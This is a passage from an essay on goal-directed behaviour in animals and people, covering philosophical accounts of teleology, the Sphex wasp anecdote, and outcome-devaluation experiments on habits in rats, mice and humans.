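Okasha would keep the idea that an inner state represents the endpoint. He argues that people often give up at the first setback or switch to another aim, so their actions may show little persistence, yet we still count these actions as goal-directed because the person had an aim in mind. For the salmon, the inner state could be a memory of the stream's smell. The tadpole is a less clear case, because biologists and philosophers disagree about whether genes represent the frog they help to build.

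If the processes that biologists call goal-directed share no inner state of this kind, they may have little in common except how they strike us, as Okasha suspects. We may be projecting goals onto a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's change into a frog and the immune system's production of T cells, since psychologists have found that from an early age people see purposes where there are none.

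This suspicion is most plausible for such a mixed collection and much weaker for a narrower group, such as systems that correct errors by negative feedback. Kidneys and thermostats both belong to that group regardless of what they remind people of.

### Guidance from outside

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, think that looking inside the system misses half of the explanation. On their theory, a goal-directed thing is guided by a much larger structure that it moves within, which they call a field. For a torpedo that homes in on a ship's sound, the field is the sound. The sound steers the torpedo back wherever it strays, which explains its persistence. The torpedo can also start from anywhere within the sound, which explains its plasticity.

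Two examples come from biology. A dung beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Uneven ground constantly turns the beetle off course, but it can correct its direction by the Milky Way. In a fruit fly embryo, the concentrations of certain molecules change gradually from one end to the other, and these gradients guide cells in forming the head and the body segments. A cell's genes alone contain no information about where the cell is in the embryo.

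Field theory is a useful reminder that a system often has to get its directions from outside itself. But the marble also moves within a large field, the Earth's gravity. McShea and Babcock deny that goal-directedness is all or nothing, so they could accept the marble as a very simple case of it, though calling an animal goal-directed would then tell us rather little about the animal. The field alone also doesn't determine the goal. A frightened fish may swim away from the same sound that the torpedo steers towards, because the two differ internally.

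### Goals that keep an organism going

A torpedo, unlike a fish, also has nothing at stake. Barandiaran and Rama build on this difference in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. An organism must keep producing and repairing its own parts, which depend on each other. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver and lungs need that blood, and the heart needs them in turn. This defines function by how the body works now rather than by what natural selection favoured in the past.

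Barandiaran and Rama's approach is meant to allow for an animal failing to reach its goal. Scientists who describe behaviour mathematically often treat a goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends to move towards, as a marble moves to the bottom of a bowl. Barandiaran and Rama object that if a goal were only an attractor, whatever state an animal ended up in would be its goal, so it could never fail, and its ultimate goal would be to die.

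They therefore set conditions on how goal-directed behaviour begins, continues and ends. It must start in relation to a goal. While it lasts, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. If it succeeds, the agent must move on to something else. If it fails, the agent must try again, adjust its method or give up in a way that makes sense given its other goals, rather than blindly repeat the same thing.

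One of their examples is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale. He tries the refrigerator, the pantry and a nearby shop, then finds some in a café. Each place is a means to getting the drink, and the drink is a means to feeling at home at the party. The highest end in this network is the continued existence of the person's whole organised way of behaving, in which habits support one another much as organs do.

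The marble fails these conditions because it has no other method to try and nothing to move on to. Barandiaran and Rama can also describe a bird that migrates to a breeding ground ruined by climate change, because the old destination still shapes how the bird navigates. But reproduction fits their account less well, though it poses no difficulty for an explanation based on natural selection. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so reaching the stream maintains neither the fish's body nor its habits.

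It is also unclear whether their account avoids represented goals. In their view, a goal need not be explicitly encoded anywhere, because it is a tension in the whole system of brain, body and surroundings. Yet something in the guest has to stay the same as he walks from the pantry to the café, and it has to concern ginger ale, or he would have accepted the first drink he saw. We could call this a tension, but it has many of the functions of a representation.

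### Organisms as agents in their own evolution

Nahas similarly objects that feedback and program theories, which are modelled on machines, leave out the agent that has the goal. A torpedo's purpose comes from the people who built it, whereas an organism's purposes are its own. He argues that an organism is an agent because its many activities fit together into a way of life.

Lewis, in *Do Organisms Have Goals and Purpose?*, goes further and claims that organisms direct their own evolution. She gives the example of ants that herd aphids, protect them from predators and drink the sugary liquid they produce. Some species carry the aphids into the nest for the colder months. She also cites an experiment in which raising zebrafish in enriched surroundings changed the body length and spine curvature of later generations. Lewis thinks natural selection and reinforcement cannot adequately explain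 such complex behaviour, and that we must treat organisms as agents with goals.

Her examples do show that organisms' behaviour can affect how their descendants evolve. Earthworms can have this effect too, by changing the soil they live in, but it doesn't follow that worms or ants aim at any evolutionary result. The complexity of farming doesn't count against natural selection either, because natural selection can build complicated behaviour in small steps.

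Lewis is more persuasive about laboratory research. Experimenters often exclude animals that are too frightened, too aggressive or unwilling to complete the training. Their results, including those from experiments on rats and levers, may therefore describe the most compliant members of a species.

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne have argued that biological agency is a concept without a research programme. To answer them, its defenders would need a prediction that follows from treating organisms as agents but not from what biologists already know about feedback, learning and selection. Lewis proposes that biologists ask what enables a living system to keep running, instead of asking Tinbergen's four questions. That is a good question, but physiologists have long asked it.

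### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett would not have asked whether the ants *really* have goals. He distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. We could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from how its program works, but it is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. We can apply it to anything, but saying that the marble wants to reach the bottom of the bowl adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity.

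Dennett saw no sharp line between systems that have real beliefs and desires and systems that only behave as if they did. He thought biologists should ask whether the intentional stance is useful for studying a particular animal, and that it often would be, because it suggests hypotheses to test.

Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that no sharp line separates creatures with real goals from those without, since most biological properties come in degrees. But borderline cases don't remove the difference between clear ones, and some attributions of goals are still plainly mistaken. Okasha also notes that if one creature had real goals and another behaved exactly as if it did, no experiment on their behaviour could tell them apart.

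But most disputes about animals don't involve perfect imitations. For example, the intentional stance gives the wrong prediction for a rat that relies on a stored value and keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. So someone who accepts Dennett's view can still learn a good deal about how an animal works by looking for situations where the stance fails.

### The wasp that was said to repeat itself forever

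For decades, the standard example of such a failure was a digger wasp, *Sphex*. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there, goes inside briefly, then comes out and pulls the cricket in for her young to eat. This makes sense if we assume that she wants to store the cricket and goes in to check the burrow. But if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the popular version, she will do this endlessly.

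*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the observation in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and she went in alone every time. But he then tried another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged their crickets straight in after two or three attempts. He treated these wasps as exceptions. Later observers also got mixed results.

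| Observer | Wasp | What happened when the prey was moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | Still checking after 40 moves |
| Fabre, second colony | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | Stopped after a few moves |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham | Great golden digger wasp | Stopped after about 4 to 7 |
| Gerard Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Stopped after up to 20 |
| Walter Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Stopped after 3 or 4 at most |
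| Jane Brockmann | Great golden digger wasp | 12 of 31 still checking after 15; 10 stopped sooner |

(Of Brockmann's other nine wasps, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons.)

The story lost its complications as people retold it. In 1931 H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described Fabre's forty trials and, immediately afterwards, the Peckhams' different result. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the story, apparently from their book, but left out the Peckhams and Fabre's name. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then quoted Wooldridge. Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is really mechanical, and Dennett was still using the word in 2003.

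Going back inside may be useful to the wasp. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so they can come out head first and seize the prey. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation to the danger of prey getting stuck in the burrow. These suggestions concern the function of the visits, and a wasp could go back inside without any thought of blockages. But they show how the intentional stance can be useful even after a wrong prediction. It leads to a new prediction that researchers could test: if the wasp is making sure the way is clear, she should check more often where the soil is loose.

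Keijzer mainly argues that moving a cricket tests only a tiny part of what these wasps do. Baerends found that a female *Ammophila* looks after several burrows at once and inspects each one before deciding how much food to bring. He replaced the burrows with plaster ones so he could change the number of caterpillars inside. What a wasp found on an inspection affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day and even the next.

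In 2025 Jeremy Field and colleagues published a study of *Ammophila* on a heath in Surrey. The University of Cambridge reports that mothers remembered the locations of up to nine separate nests and fed their young in order of age, which reduced the risk of starvation. Hundreds of other females' nests were nearby, but according to LBC, only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest.

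The researchers also swapped some of the caterpillars while mothers were preparing their burrows. The University of Exeter says that mothers given larger caterpillars waited longer before bringing more food to that nest, and started nests for other offspring in the meantime. They made more mistakes when they had more young to look after, or when a death had changed the feeding order. The researchers conclude that the wasps used information about what had happened, where and when, according to the study's abstract in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*.

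These results show that the wasp doesn't just run one fixed routine, but they don't show that she represents a well-fed grub and acts to bring it about. She might keep something like a timer for each nest and set it for longer after a bigger caterpillar. The researchers told the BBC, in *Scientists reveal 'remarkable' wasp memory*, that they did not yet know how the wasps manage it. Her memory is good evidence that she stores facts about her nests, which is one thing a creature with represented goals would need to do.

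### The spider's detour

The spider *Portia* has a reputation for planning, but Okasha, following Louise Barrett, attributes its detours to a simple rule about horizontal lines. Such a rule can produce an efficient detour because, where the spider hunts, an unbroken horizontal line is often a branch or stem it can walk along.

Later experiments suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested fifteen species of *Portia* and related spiders. Each spider started on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, one containing prey. To reach a box, it had to climb down and take one of two roundabout walkways. It could no longer see the prey once it had left the tower, and sometimes it had to pass the start of the wrong walkway before reaching the right one. All fifteen species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

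The spiders can't have made these choices by responding only to what they saw at each moment, because nothing in view at the bottom of the tower showed which walkway led to the prey. They may well use horizontal lines to trace a route while looking around from the top, but they must also retain some information on the way down, even if only which way to go.

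## Does behaviour change when its outcome loses value?

*Portia* remembers which way to go, but that doesn't tell us whether it goes because it wants the prey. To find out, we would have to make the prey unattractive after the spider had seen it and check whether the spider still set off. Psychologists have long run similar tests on rats by putting them off a food they had learned to work for.

### How the test works

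In an outcome devaluation experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. While the lever is out of reach, the experimenter makes the pellets less appealing to the rat, for example by making it ill with a lithium chloride injection after it has eaten some, or by letting it eat its fill of them. The experimenter then returns the lever and counts how often the rat presses it.

During this last stage, pressing produces no pellets, because delivering them would spoil the test. Even a rat that pressed out of habit would press less after getting a disgusting pellet, as the law of effect predicts. Without pellets, the rat can only use what it has already learned. It will press less and less anyway because it gets nothing, so the experimenter compares it with rats that still like the pellets.

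Many experimenters then run a second test in which pressing brings pellets again. Suppose a rat presses as usual in the first test and slows down in the second. The rat did dislike the pellets, but this did not affect its pressing until it tasted one in the second test.

The choice of control group matters too, because illness might make a rat press less for reasons unrelated to the pellets. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by giving hungry rats two foods, one earned by pressing and one free. They then used illness to put half of the rats off the earned food and half off the free food. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, but the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less. A second experiment, in which the two foods alternated within each session, gave the same result.

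### From failure to a rule about training

Adams had tried to show this effect in 1980 and failed, as had other researchers in the 1970s. Perez and Dickinson (2019) point out in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* that the failed experiments all rewarded rats on an interval schedule, on which a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson succeeded with a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of bringing a pellet.

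Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the amounts of training in the main early experiments:

| Experiment | Training | Did rats press less for the devalued food? |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1980 | One session with every press rewarded, then four half-hour sessions on an interval schedule averaging one minute | No |
| Adams and Dickinson, 1981 | 50 pellets with every press rewarded, then 50 on a ratio schedule averaging nine presses | Yes |
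| Adams, 1982, short training | 100 pellets, every press rewarded | Yes |
| Adams, 1982, long training | 500 pellets, every press rewarded | No |
| Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams, 1983, ratio | Initial training, then 60 pellets on a ratio schedule | Yes |
| Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams, 1983, interval | Initial training, then 60 pellets on an interval schedule | No |

In the 1980 and 1982 experiments, the rats that had ignored the devaluation pressed less once the pellets returned, so a weak aversion to the pellets can't explain why devaluation had no effect at first.

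Adams's 1982 comparison suggests that repetition turns an action into a habit, but in his other experiments the spacing of training and the number of pellets eaten also made a difference. In one, rats earned only 100 pellets but had to press about as many times as the rats that earned 500. They pressed less after the food was devalued if their training had taken two days, but not if it had taken ten. In another, rats earned 100 pellets and also received several hundred free ones while the lever was out of reach. These rats kept pressing after the devaluation, as if they had earned all the pellets.

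Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams checked whether ratio schedules simply gave rats more pellets per press or more pellets per minute. They matched one pair of groups on the chance that a press would bring a pellet, and another pair on the time between pellets. In both pairs, devaluing the pellets reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule.

Dickinson's explanation is that a rat learns what pressing does by noticing that more pressing brings more food. On a ratio schedule, the number of pellets a minute (*Y*) is proportional to the number of presses a minute (*B*). On an interval schedule, a widely used formula is

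*Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*)

where *t* is the average interval and *a* depends on how the animal spreads out its presses. Suppose that one press in 20 pays off on the ratio schedule, and that *t* and *a* are both 1 on the interval schedule.

| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, ratio | Pellets per minute, interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 0.98 |

A rat on the ratio schedule doubles its food by pressing twice as fast, while one on the interval schedule gets almost no extra food. Long training could have a similar effect on any schedule, because an experienced rat presses so steadily that it rarely finds out what happens when it stops.

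This would also explain some apparent exceptions. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to make two responses for the same food, one far more often than the other, and a third response for a different food. Devaluing the shared food reduced the heavily trained response as much as the lightly trained one. Kosaki and Dickinson later trained rats on interval schedules with either one lever or two. Only the rats that had chosen between two levers with different foods pressed less after a food was devalued, even when just one lever was present during the test. While a rat is pressing one lever, it isn't pressing the other or getting that lever's food, so it keeps experiencing the connection between pressing and food.

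A series of experiments from Mark Bouton's laboratory is harder to explain this way. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn pellets by pressing only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and more than 1,000 pellets, they still pressed less once the pellets made them ill. Rats that can press at any time may form a habit after about 360 pellets. Some of the tones had ended without giving the rats a chance to earn a pellet. When the experimenters ensured that every tone included at least one pellet, rats with the same number of rewarded presses formed a habit.

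Pressing and food went together in both groups, since the rats pressed and ate during the tone and did little of either outside it. The groups differed in whether the tone reliably predicted food. Bouton suggests that an animal stops paying attention to what it is doing once the reward is no longer in doubt, and that habits form when attention lapses. Some of his evidence doesn't fit this explanation, because rats that pressed a lever whenever it slid into the box formed a habit even when only half of the insertions led to food. His evidence still shows that a rat can practise an action a thousand times without forming a habit.

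### Changing what the lever does

Devaluation changes what the rat wants. To test whether it also knows that pressing brings food, experimenters weaken the connection between the two, which they call contingency degradation. The strength of the connection is roughly

Δ*P* = *P*(food | press) − *P*(food | no press)

Suppose food has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any second when the rat presses the lever, and no chance in any second when it doesn't. Then Δ*P* is 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers free food in 5 per cent of the seconds without a press, Δ*P* falls to zero. Presses bring food as often as before, but the rat no longer needs to make them. In the most demanding version, an omission schedule, pressing delays or cancels food that would otherwise arrive, so Δ*P* is negative.

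A rat might press a lever less just because free food fills it up or keeps it at the food tray. Comparing two levers helps to rule this out, because these effects should apply to both. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to earn pellets from two levers, 120 from each lever for one group and 360 for the other. Sugar solution then began to arrive for free about every 30 seconds. Both levers still produced pellets, but pressing one of them delayed the sugar. The rats with less training pressed that lever less than the other, while the rats with more training didn't distinguish between them.

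After long training, therefore, neither the rat's present desire for the food nor its knowledge of what the response brings seems to control the response. These are the two things that make an action goal-directed.

### Responses that throw food away

Omission schedules have also revealed behaviour that neither a goal nor past reinforcement can explain. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams lit a small disc for a few seconds before giving pigeons grain. Pigeons in this situation soon start pecking the disc, even though they would get the grain without pecking. Williams and Williams then changed the setup so that any peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. A bird that didn't peck would have been fed every time, yet most of the birds kept pecking and lost much of their food.

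An instrumental response should have died away, so the best explanation is Pavlovian. The light signals food, and pigeons peck at signals for food as they peck at grain. Herbert Jenkins and Bruce Moore found in 1973 that the way pigeons peck depends on what the light signals. If it signals food, they peck with the open beak they use to seize grain, and if it signals water, they make the slower movements they use to drink.

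Federico Sanabria and colleagues reported in 2006 that cancelling the food does reduce pecking. So some learning from consequences occurs alongside the Pavlovian response, but it isn't strong enough to stop the bird from pecking.

Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied with Skinner, ran into the same problem in their business training animals for shows and advertisements. They described their failures in a 1961 article, *The Misbehavior of Organisms*. They had taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. When they required two coins, the raccoon wouldn't let go of them. It rubbed them together and dipped them into the box and out again, sometimes for minutes, the way raccoons handle food such as crayfish. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. They were quick at first, but over some weeks they began dropping the coins, pushing them along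 the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. One pig ended up taking about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

The rubbing and rooting delayed the food, so the law of effect predicts they would fade. Instead, they increased as the animals came to associate the coins more closely with eating. The Brelands called this instinctive drift.

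Wayne Hershberger's chicks may belong here too. They kept running after a food bowl that moved in the same direction as they did, but twice as fast. When a chick ran 10 centimetres towards the bowl, the distance between them grew by 10 centimetres, and when the chick walked 10 centimetres away, the distance shrank by the same amount. A chick that started 100 centimetres from the bowl could therefore reach it by walking 100 centimetres away. The chicks never mastered this, although they had seen the bowl come closer whenever they moved back.

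This evidence is weaker than the pigeon evidence because the chicks sometimes caught the bowl anyway. A chick could also want the food but not understand such a strange arrangement. Still, the results fit a simple tendency to approach things associated with food. In ordinary surroundings this tendency looks just like a goal, because food bowls don't move away when approached and pecking at grain doesn't make it disappear.

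These cases also make devaluation experiments harder to interpret. Holland and Straub found in 1979 that rats react less to a signal for food after illness has put them off the food, so devaluation can weaken a Pavlovian response. Perhaps a rat presses a lever because the lever has become a signal for pellets and attracts the rat. When the pellets come to disgust the rat, the lever may no longer attract it, so it presses less.

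In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues gave rats a pole they could push to either side, with each direction bringing a different food. After the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less in the direction that used to bring it. A general attraction to the pole couldn't explain the difference, because the pole had the same association with both foods. The rats must have known which movement led to which food.

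### Separate circuits for actions and habits

If habits are a separate kind of learning, brain damage should be able to disrupt them without disrupting goal-directed action, and vice versa. Experiments on rats have found this in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps to select movements. Nelson describes work by Henry Yin and colleagues, who trained rats on interval schedules for long enough to form a habit. Rats with damage to the outer part of the striatum, called the dorsolateral striatum, still pressed the lever less for a devalued food. Damage to a region nearer the middle made rats insensitive to devaluation and to changes in what the lever did.

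In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau found a similar pair of regions in the rat's prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Damage to the prelimbic cortex made pressing insensitive to devaluation even after little training, while damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex kept pressing goal-directed even after a lot of training. When they switched off the infralimbic cortex in rats that had already formed a habit, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. So the rats still knew what pressing was for, but something had been keeping that knowledge from affecting what they did. Bouton's behavioural findings agree, since moving a rat to a different box or giving it an unexpected reward can also restore goal-directed control.

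*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) repeats much of this in one procedure. The researchers held each mouse's head still so that later researchers could watch the same brain cells while a habit formed. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After some initial training, one group had two days on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, and the other had seven. Before each test, a mouse spent 45 minutes drinking either the flavour it had earned or the other one. In the ten-minute test, the mice with two days on the schedule pressed much less if they had filled up on the flavour they had earned. For the mice with seven days, the flavour they had filled up on made no difference.

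On the omission schedule, the drink came every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock. The mice with more training pressed more and so received less to drink. They also pressed more in a test the next day.

Manusky and colleagues then used a virus to make neurons in the dorsolateral striatum respond to a drug by becoming less active. They gave the drug only before the tests, when training was over. Mice with seven days of training now behaved like mice with two, in both the devaluation and the omission tests. Mice that received the drug and a harmless virus kept their habit. Earlier lesion studies had damaged the region before training and couldn't tell whether rats needed it to learn a habit or to carry one out. This experiment shows that mice need it to carry one out. (The evidence is a little less extensive than it looks, because the researchers counted the control mice from the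 drug experiment in their first comparison as well.)

These mice were still goal-directed after two days on an interval schedule, whereas the rats in the 1983 study were not after 60 pellets. The species, rewards and initial training all differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they show that it is risky to assume a particular schedule or number of sessions will produce a habit.

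The brain could learn a response that takes no account of its outcome by storing a value like *V*, but that value still depends on reward. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported evidence for a kind of learning that doesn't. They trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound, and measured dopamine, a chemical that neurons release to influence other neurons. In many parts of the brain, dopamine rises when a reward is better than expected. At the rear of the striatum, it instead followed the difference between the movement a mouse made and the movement the sound predicted. They manipulated this signal and showed that it strengthens the association between a sound and a movement through repetition, regardless of the movement's value.

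We can compare this with the stored value by writing a similar rule. Let *H* be the strength of a habit, and let it move a fifth of the way towards 1 every time the animal makes the response:

*H* ← *H* + 0.2(1 − *H*)

Reward doesn't appear in this rule. Suppose *V* and *H* are both 0.67 when the pellets become disgusting. After two more presses that each bring a disgusting pellet, *V* falls to 0.43, while *H* rises to 0.79.

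A rule like *H* can't fully explain habits, because Adams's heavily trained rats did press less once they tasted the pellets again. It also can't explain how they learned to press, since it would strengthen a useless movement as readily as a useful one. Greenstreet and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their model, in which an animal first finds the right movement by learning from reward, and repetition then stabilises it. Thorndike's cats may have learned in both ways. Success led them to pull the loop, and eventually they may have pulled it partly because they had done so many times before.

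### Do people form habits in the laboratory?

Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to create habits in people in an experiment. The best-known success was a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, in which people pressed keys in a brain scanner to earn two kinds of snack. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group pressed as much as before.

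de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the same effect in five experiments and failed every time. Two of these followed Tricomi's procedure. In another, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to the left or right wrist. Some practised on two trials for each signal and others on 33. The experimenters then unplugged one of the electrodes in front of them. People who had formed a habit should have gone on pressing the pedal for that wrist, but longer practice didn't make this more likely.

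Two larger attempts to repeat Tricomi's result also failed, one by Eva Pool and colleagues at several laboratories and the other by Rani Gera and colleagues with participants in a scanner. Neither found that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day. When both teams sorted their participants statistically by how much they had changed their behaviour, most had hardly changed it, whether they had trained for one day or three. They concluded that the task created habits so readily that one day was enough.

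Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation*: many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned during the test, and they could take it home. Some may have stopped eating early out of embarrassment or to get the experiment over with. Others may have pressed out of boredom. In all these cases, a person could press for the "devalued" snack on purpose but appear to be acting out of habit.

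To test this, they replaced the snacks with money. Students at the University of Málaga saw abstract patterns on a screen and pressed keys to collect diamonds or gold bars, which added equally to their payment. The experiment excluded 16 people who hadn't learned which pattern went with which reward, leaving 107. Of these, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. They then saw a message announcing a crisis, after which collecting gold would cost them money. In the test that followed, pressing the keys brought neither diamonds nor gold.

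Both groups sharply reduced their pressing for the reward that had become a loss, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The same kind of sorting that Pool and Gera had used put 71 people in a group that responded strongly to the change and 36 in a group that responded less. If three days of training had built stronger habits, more of the people with three days should have been in the second group. There were fewer:

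| Training | Responded strongly | Responded less | Share that responded less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 31 | 24 | 44% |
| Three days | 40 | 12 | 23% |

Most of the people who responded less still responded, and on average they changed their behaviour about as much as the sensitive groups in the earlier studies. People who still rated the devalued reward as fairly pleasant tended to keep pressing for it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from Pool and from Gera and found the same pattern. The change in behaviour depended on how much people had gone off that particular snack, not on how much their hunger had fallen.

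They also found a fault in the way all three studies sorted people. Each person's score is the change in their rate of pressing for the valued reward minus the change for the devalued one. Suppose two people stop pressing for the devalued reward and keep pressing for the other at the same rate as before. If one had been pressing for the devalued reward three times a second, her score is 0 − (−3) = 3. If the other had been pressing for it once every five seconds, his score is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. The method would count him as insensitive to the outcome, even though he responded to its loss of value as fully as he could.

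This is strong evidence that the earlier studies overestimated how many people had formed habits, but it doesn't show that none of them had. The correlations between how well the devaluation worked and how much people changed their behaviour were modest, at 0.32 in the new data, 0.28 in Gera's and 0.20 in Pool's, so much of the variation is unexplained. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted that their participants would form a single goal-directed group, but found two. They also had no comparison group that ate snacks, so the improvement might come from using money or written instructions rather than a more thorough devaluation.

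Using money also makes habits less likely to show up in the test. A snack that someone is tired of is worth roughly nothing, but the gold had become a loss, so people had a stronger reason to stop themselves from pressing. They also had plenty of time to do so. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues accept this point and say they can't know whether habits formed during training. They think habits show up only when people have to act fast. In an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, people learned which key to press for each of four symbols, and the experimenters then swapped the keys for two of them. When people had to respond very quickly, those with four days of practice made more of the old responses than those with one session. The difference vanished when they had longer to prepare.

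They also argue, less convincingly, that strong habits after a single day would contradict the idea of a habit, since habits should grow with training. But the interval-trained rats in the 1983 study ignored devaluation after very little training, and Bouton's rats remained goal-directed after a thousand rewards. The amount of training is one influence on habits, and it shouldn't be part of the definition. The case against Pool and Gera rests on evidence that many people still wanted the food, and it is stronger without this argument.

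### What a result allows us to conclude

Suppose a rat presses a lever less after the food it delivers has been devalued, without having tasted that food again at the lever, and the experimenter has controlled for illness and for the attraction of the lever itself. Past reward alone doesn't explain this behaviour. Something in the rat connects pressing the lever with that food, and the food's present value affects the pressing through that connection. The rat therefore has a represented goal, though this need not involve much planning. The rat might go through the steps from lever to pellet every time, or it might store a simple list of what each response brings and look up what those things are now worth.

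A negative result is harder to interpret, because an animal or a person can fail to respond to devaluation for several reasons.

| Why the response may continue | How an experimenter can check |
|---|---|
| The subject still wants the outcome | Offer it the outcome, and look at each individual as well as the average |
| It never learned which response brings which outcome | Test this knowledge before the devaluation |
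| It is responding for some other reason, such as boredom | Remove the other reason, or make responding costly |
| It has the knowledge but not enough time or attention to use it | Give it longer to respond |
| It has formed a habit | Look for insensitivity to omission too, and for whether suppressing the dorsolateral striatum restores sensitivity |

Rats also sometimes need to taste a food in a new state, such as when they are no longer hungry, before its lower value affects their behaviour. Even when the experimenter can rule out these other reasons, insensitivity to devaluation may come from weak goal-directed control rather than a strong habit. De Wit and colleagues favour this interpretation for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often do badly on devaluation tests.

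We also can't infer from one habitual response in one setting whether the animal has goals elsewhere. Nelson quotes an example from a diary study by the psychologist James Reason. A man going to fetch his car passed through the back porch on the way to the garage and stopped to put on his wellington boots and gardening jacket. The porch had triggered the wrong routine, but he still meant to get the car.

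## Does felt wanting do causal work?

A rat that stops pressing a lever because the pellets now disgust it has a represented goal. The test doesn't tell us whether the rat feels any desire for pellets, or whether such a feeling would affect what it does. Skinner thought that feelings were by-products of the processes that cause behaviour. Most people assume the opposite about themselves, partly because they treat three different claims as one:

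- **Representation:** the person acts on a represented goal.
- **Feeling:** the goal is also a felt one, and the feeling affects what she does.
- **Report:** what the person says about her reasons is accurate.

A represented goal can guide action without being felt. A thirsty woman, for example, might walk to the kitchen for water while thinking about something else. Or she might feel her thirst, act on it, and later say that she went to fetch a pan. Most experiments test only whether represented goals guide action, whether felt wants do, or whether people report their reasons accurately, but people often cite the results as evidence about one of the other questions.

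### Rats have to learn what a food is worth

In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food they had never eaten. He then made some of them hungry and tested them with a lever that delivered nothing. Hunger made the rats press more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, rats that had learned to press while hungry went on pressing when they were full, unless they had already eaten the food while full.

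Balleine and Anthony Dickinson call this process incentive learning. An animal learns how good an outcome is in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) found the same thing with thirst. One group of rats drank a sweet solution while thirsty, and another drank it while not thirsty. Both groups then learned to press a lever for it when they weren't thirsty. In the test, thirst increased pressing only in the rats that had drunk the solution while thirsty. Once the lever delivered the drink again, both groups of thirsty rats pressed it rapidly. The drink was therefore just as rewarding to the rats that had never tried it while thirsty, but they hadn't known that in advance.

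In a second experiment, rats learned to press two levers for two different drinks, one of which they had tried while thirsty. When they became thirsty again, they favoured the lever that had produced that drink, so the earlier tasting hadn't simply made them more active.

These experiments show that the represented value a rat uses to decide whether to press can lag behind what its body needs.

### The watermelon in Palermo

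Dickinson and Balleine (2010), in a chapter of *Pleasures of the Brain*, argue that conscious feeling updates this value. They begin with a holiday in Sicily, where Dickinson ate his first watermelon and found it delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was sick. A couple of days later he was thirsty and went back for more watermelon. The sight of it made him briefly nauseous, but he ignored this because he remembered how good it had been. When he tasted it, it disgusted him. The sickness had given him an aversion to watermelon, but he hadn't known about it when he set out.

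They repeated the episode with thirsty rats. The rats learned in a single session to press a lever for sugar water, then received an injection that made them mildly ill. When they next had access to the lever, they pressed it as much as before, but stopped once they tasted the sugar water. Other rats tasted the sugar water in a separate cage before the test, and these rats did not press the lever for it.

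Dickinson and Balleine conclude that one system represents actions and their outcomes, while another reacts to bodily conditions such as poisoning and thirst. The two systems have no direct connection but interact through conscious experience. When a rat feels disgust while perceiving sugar water, it learns that sugar water is something to avoid. On this theory, feelings affect behaviour by setting the value of outcomes. The rat may need to feel something when it tastes the drink, but it needn't feel any desire later when it presses the lever.

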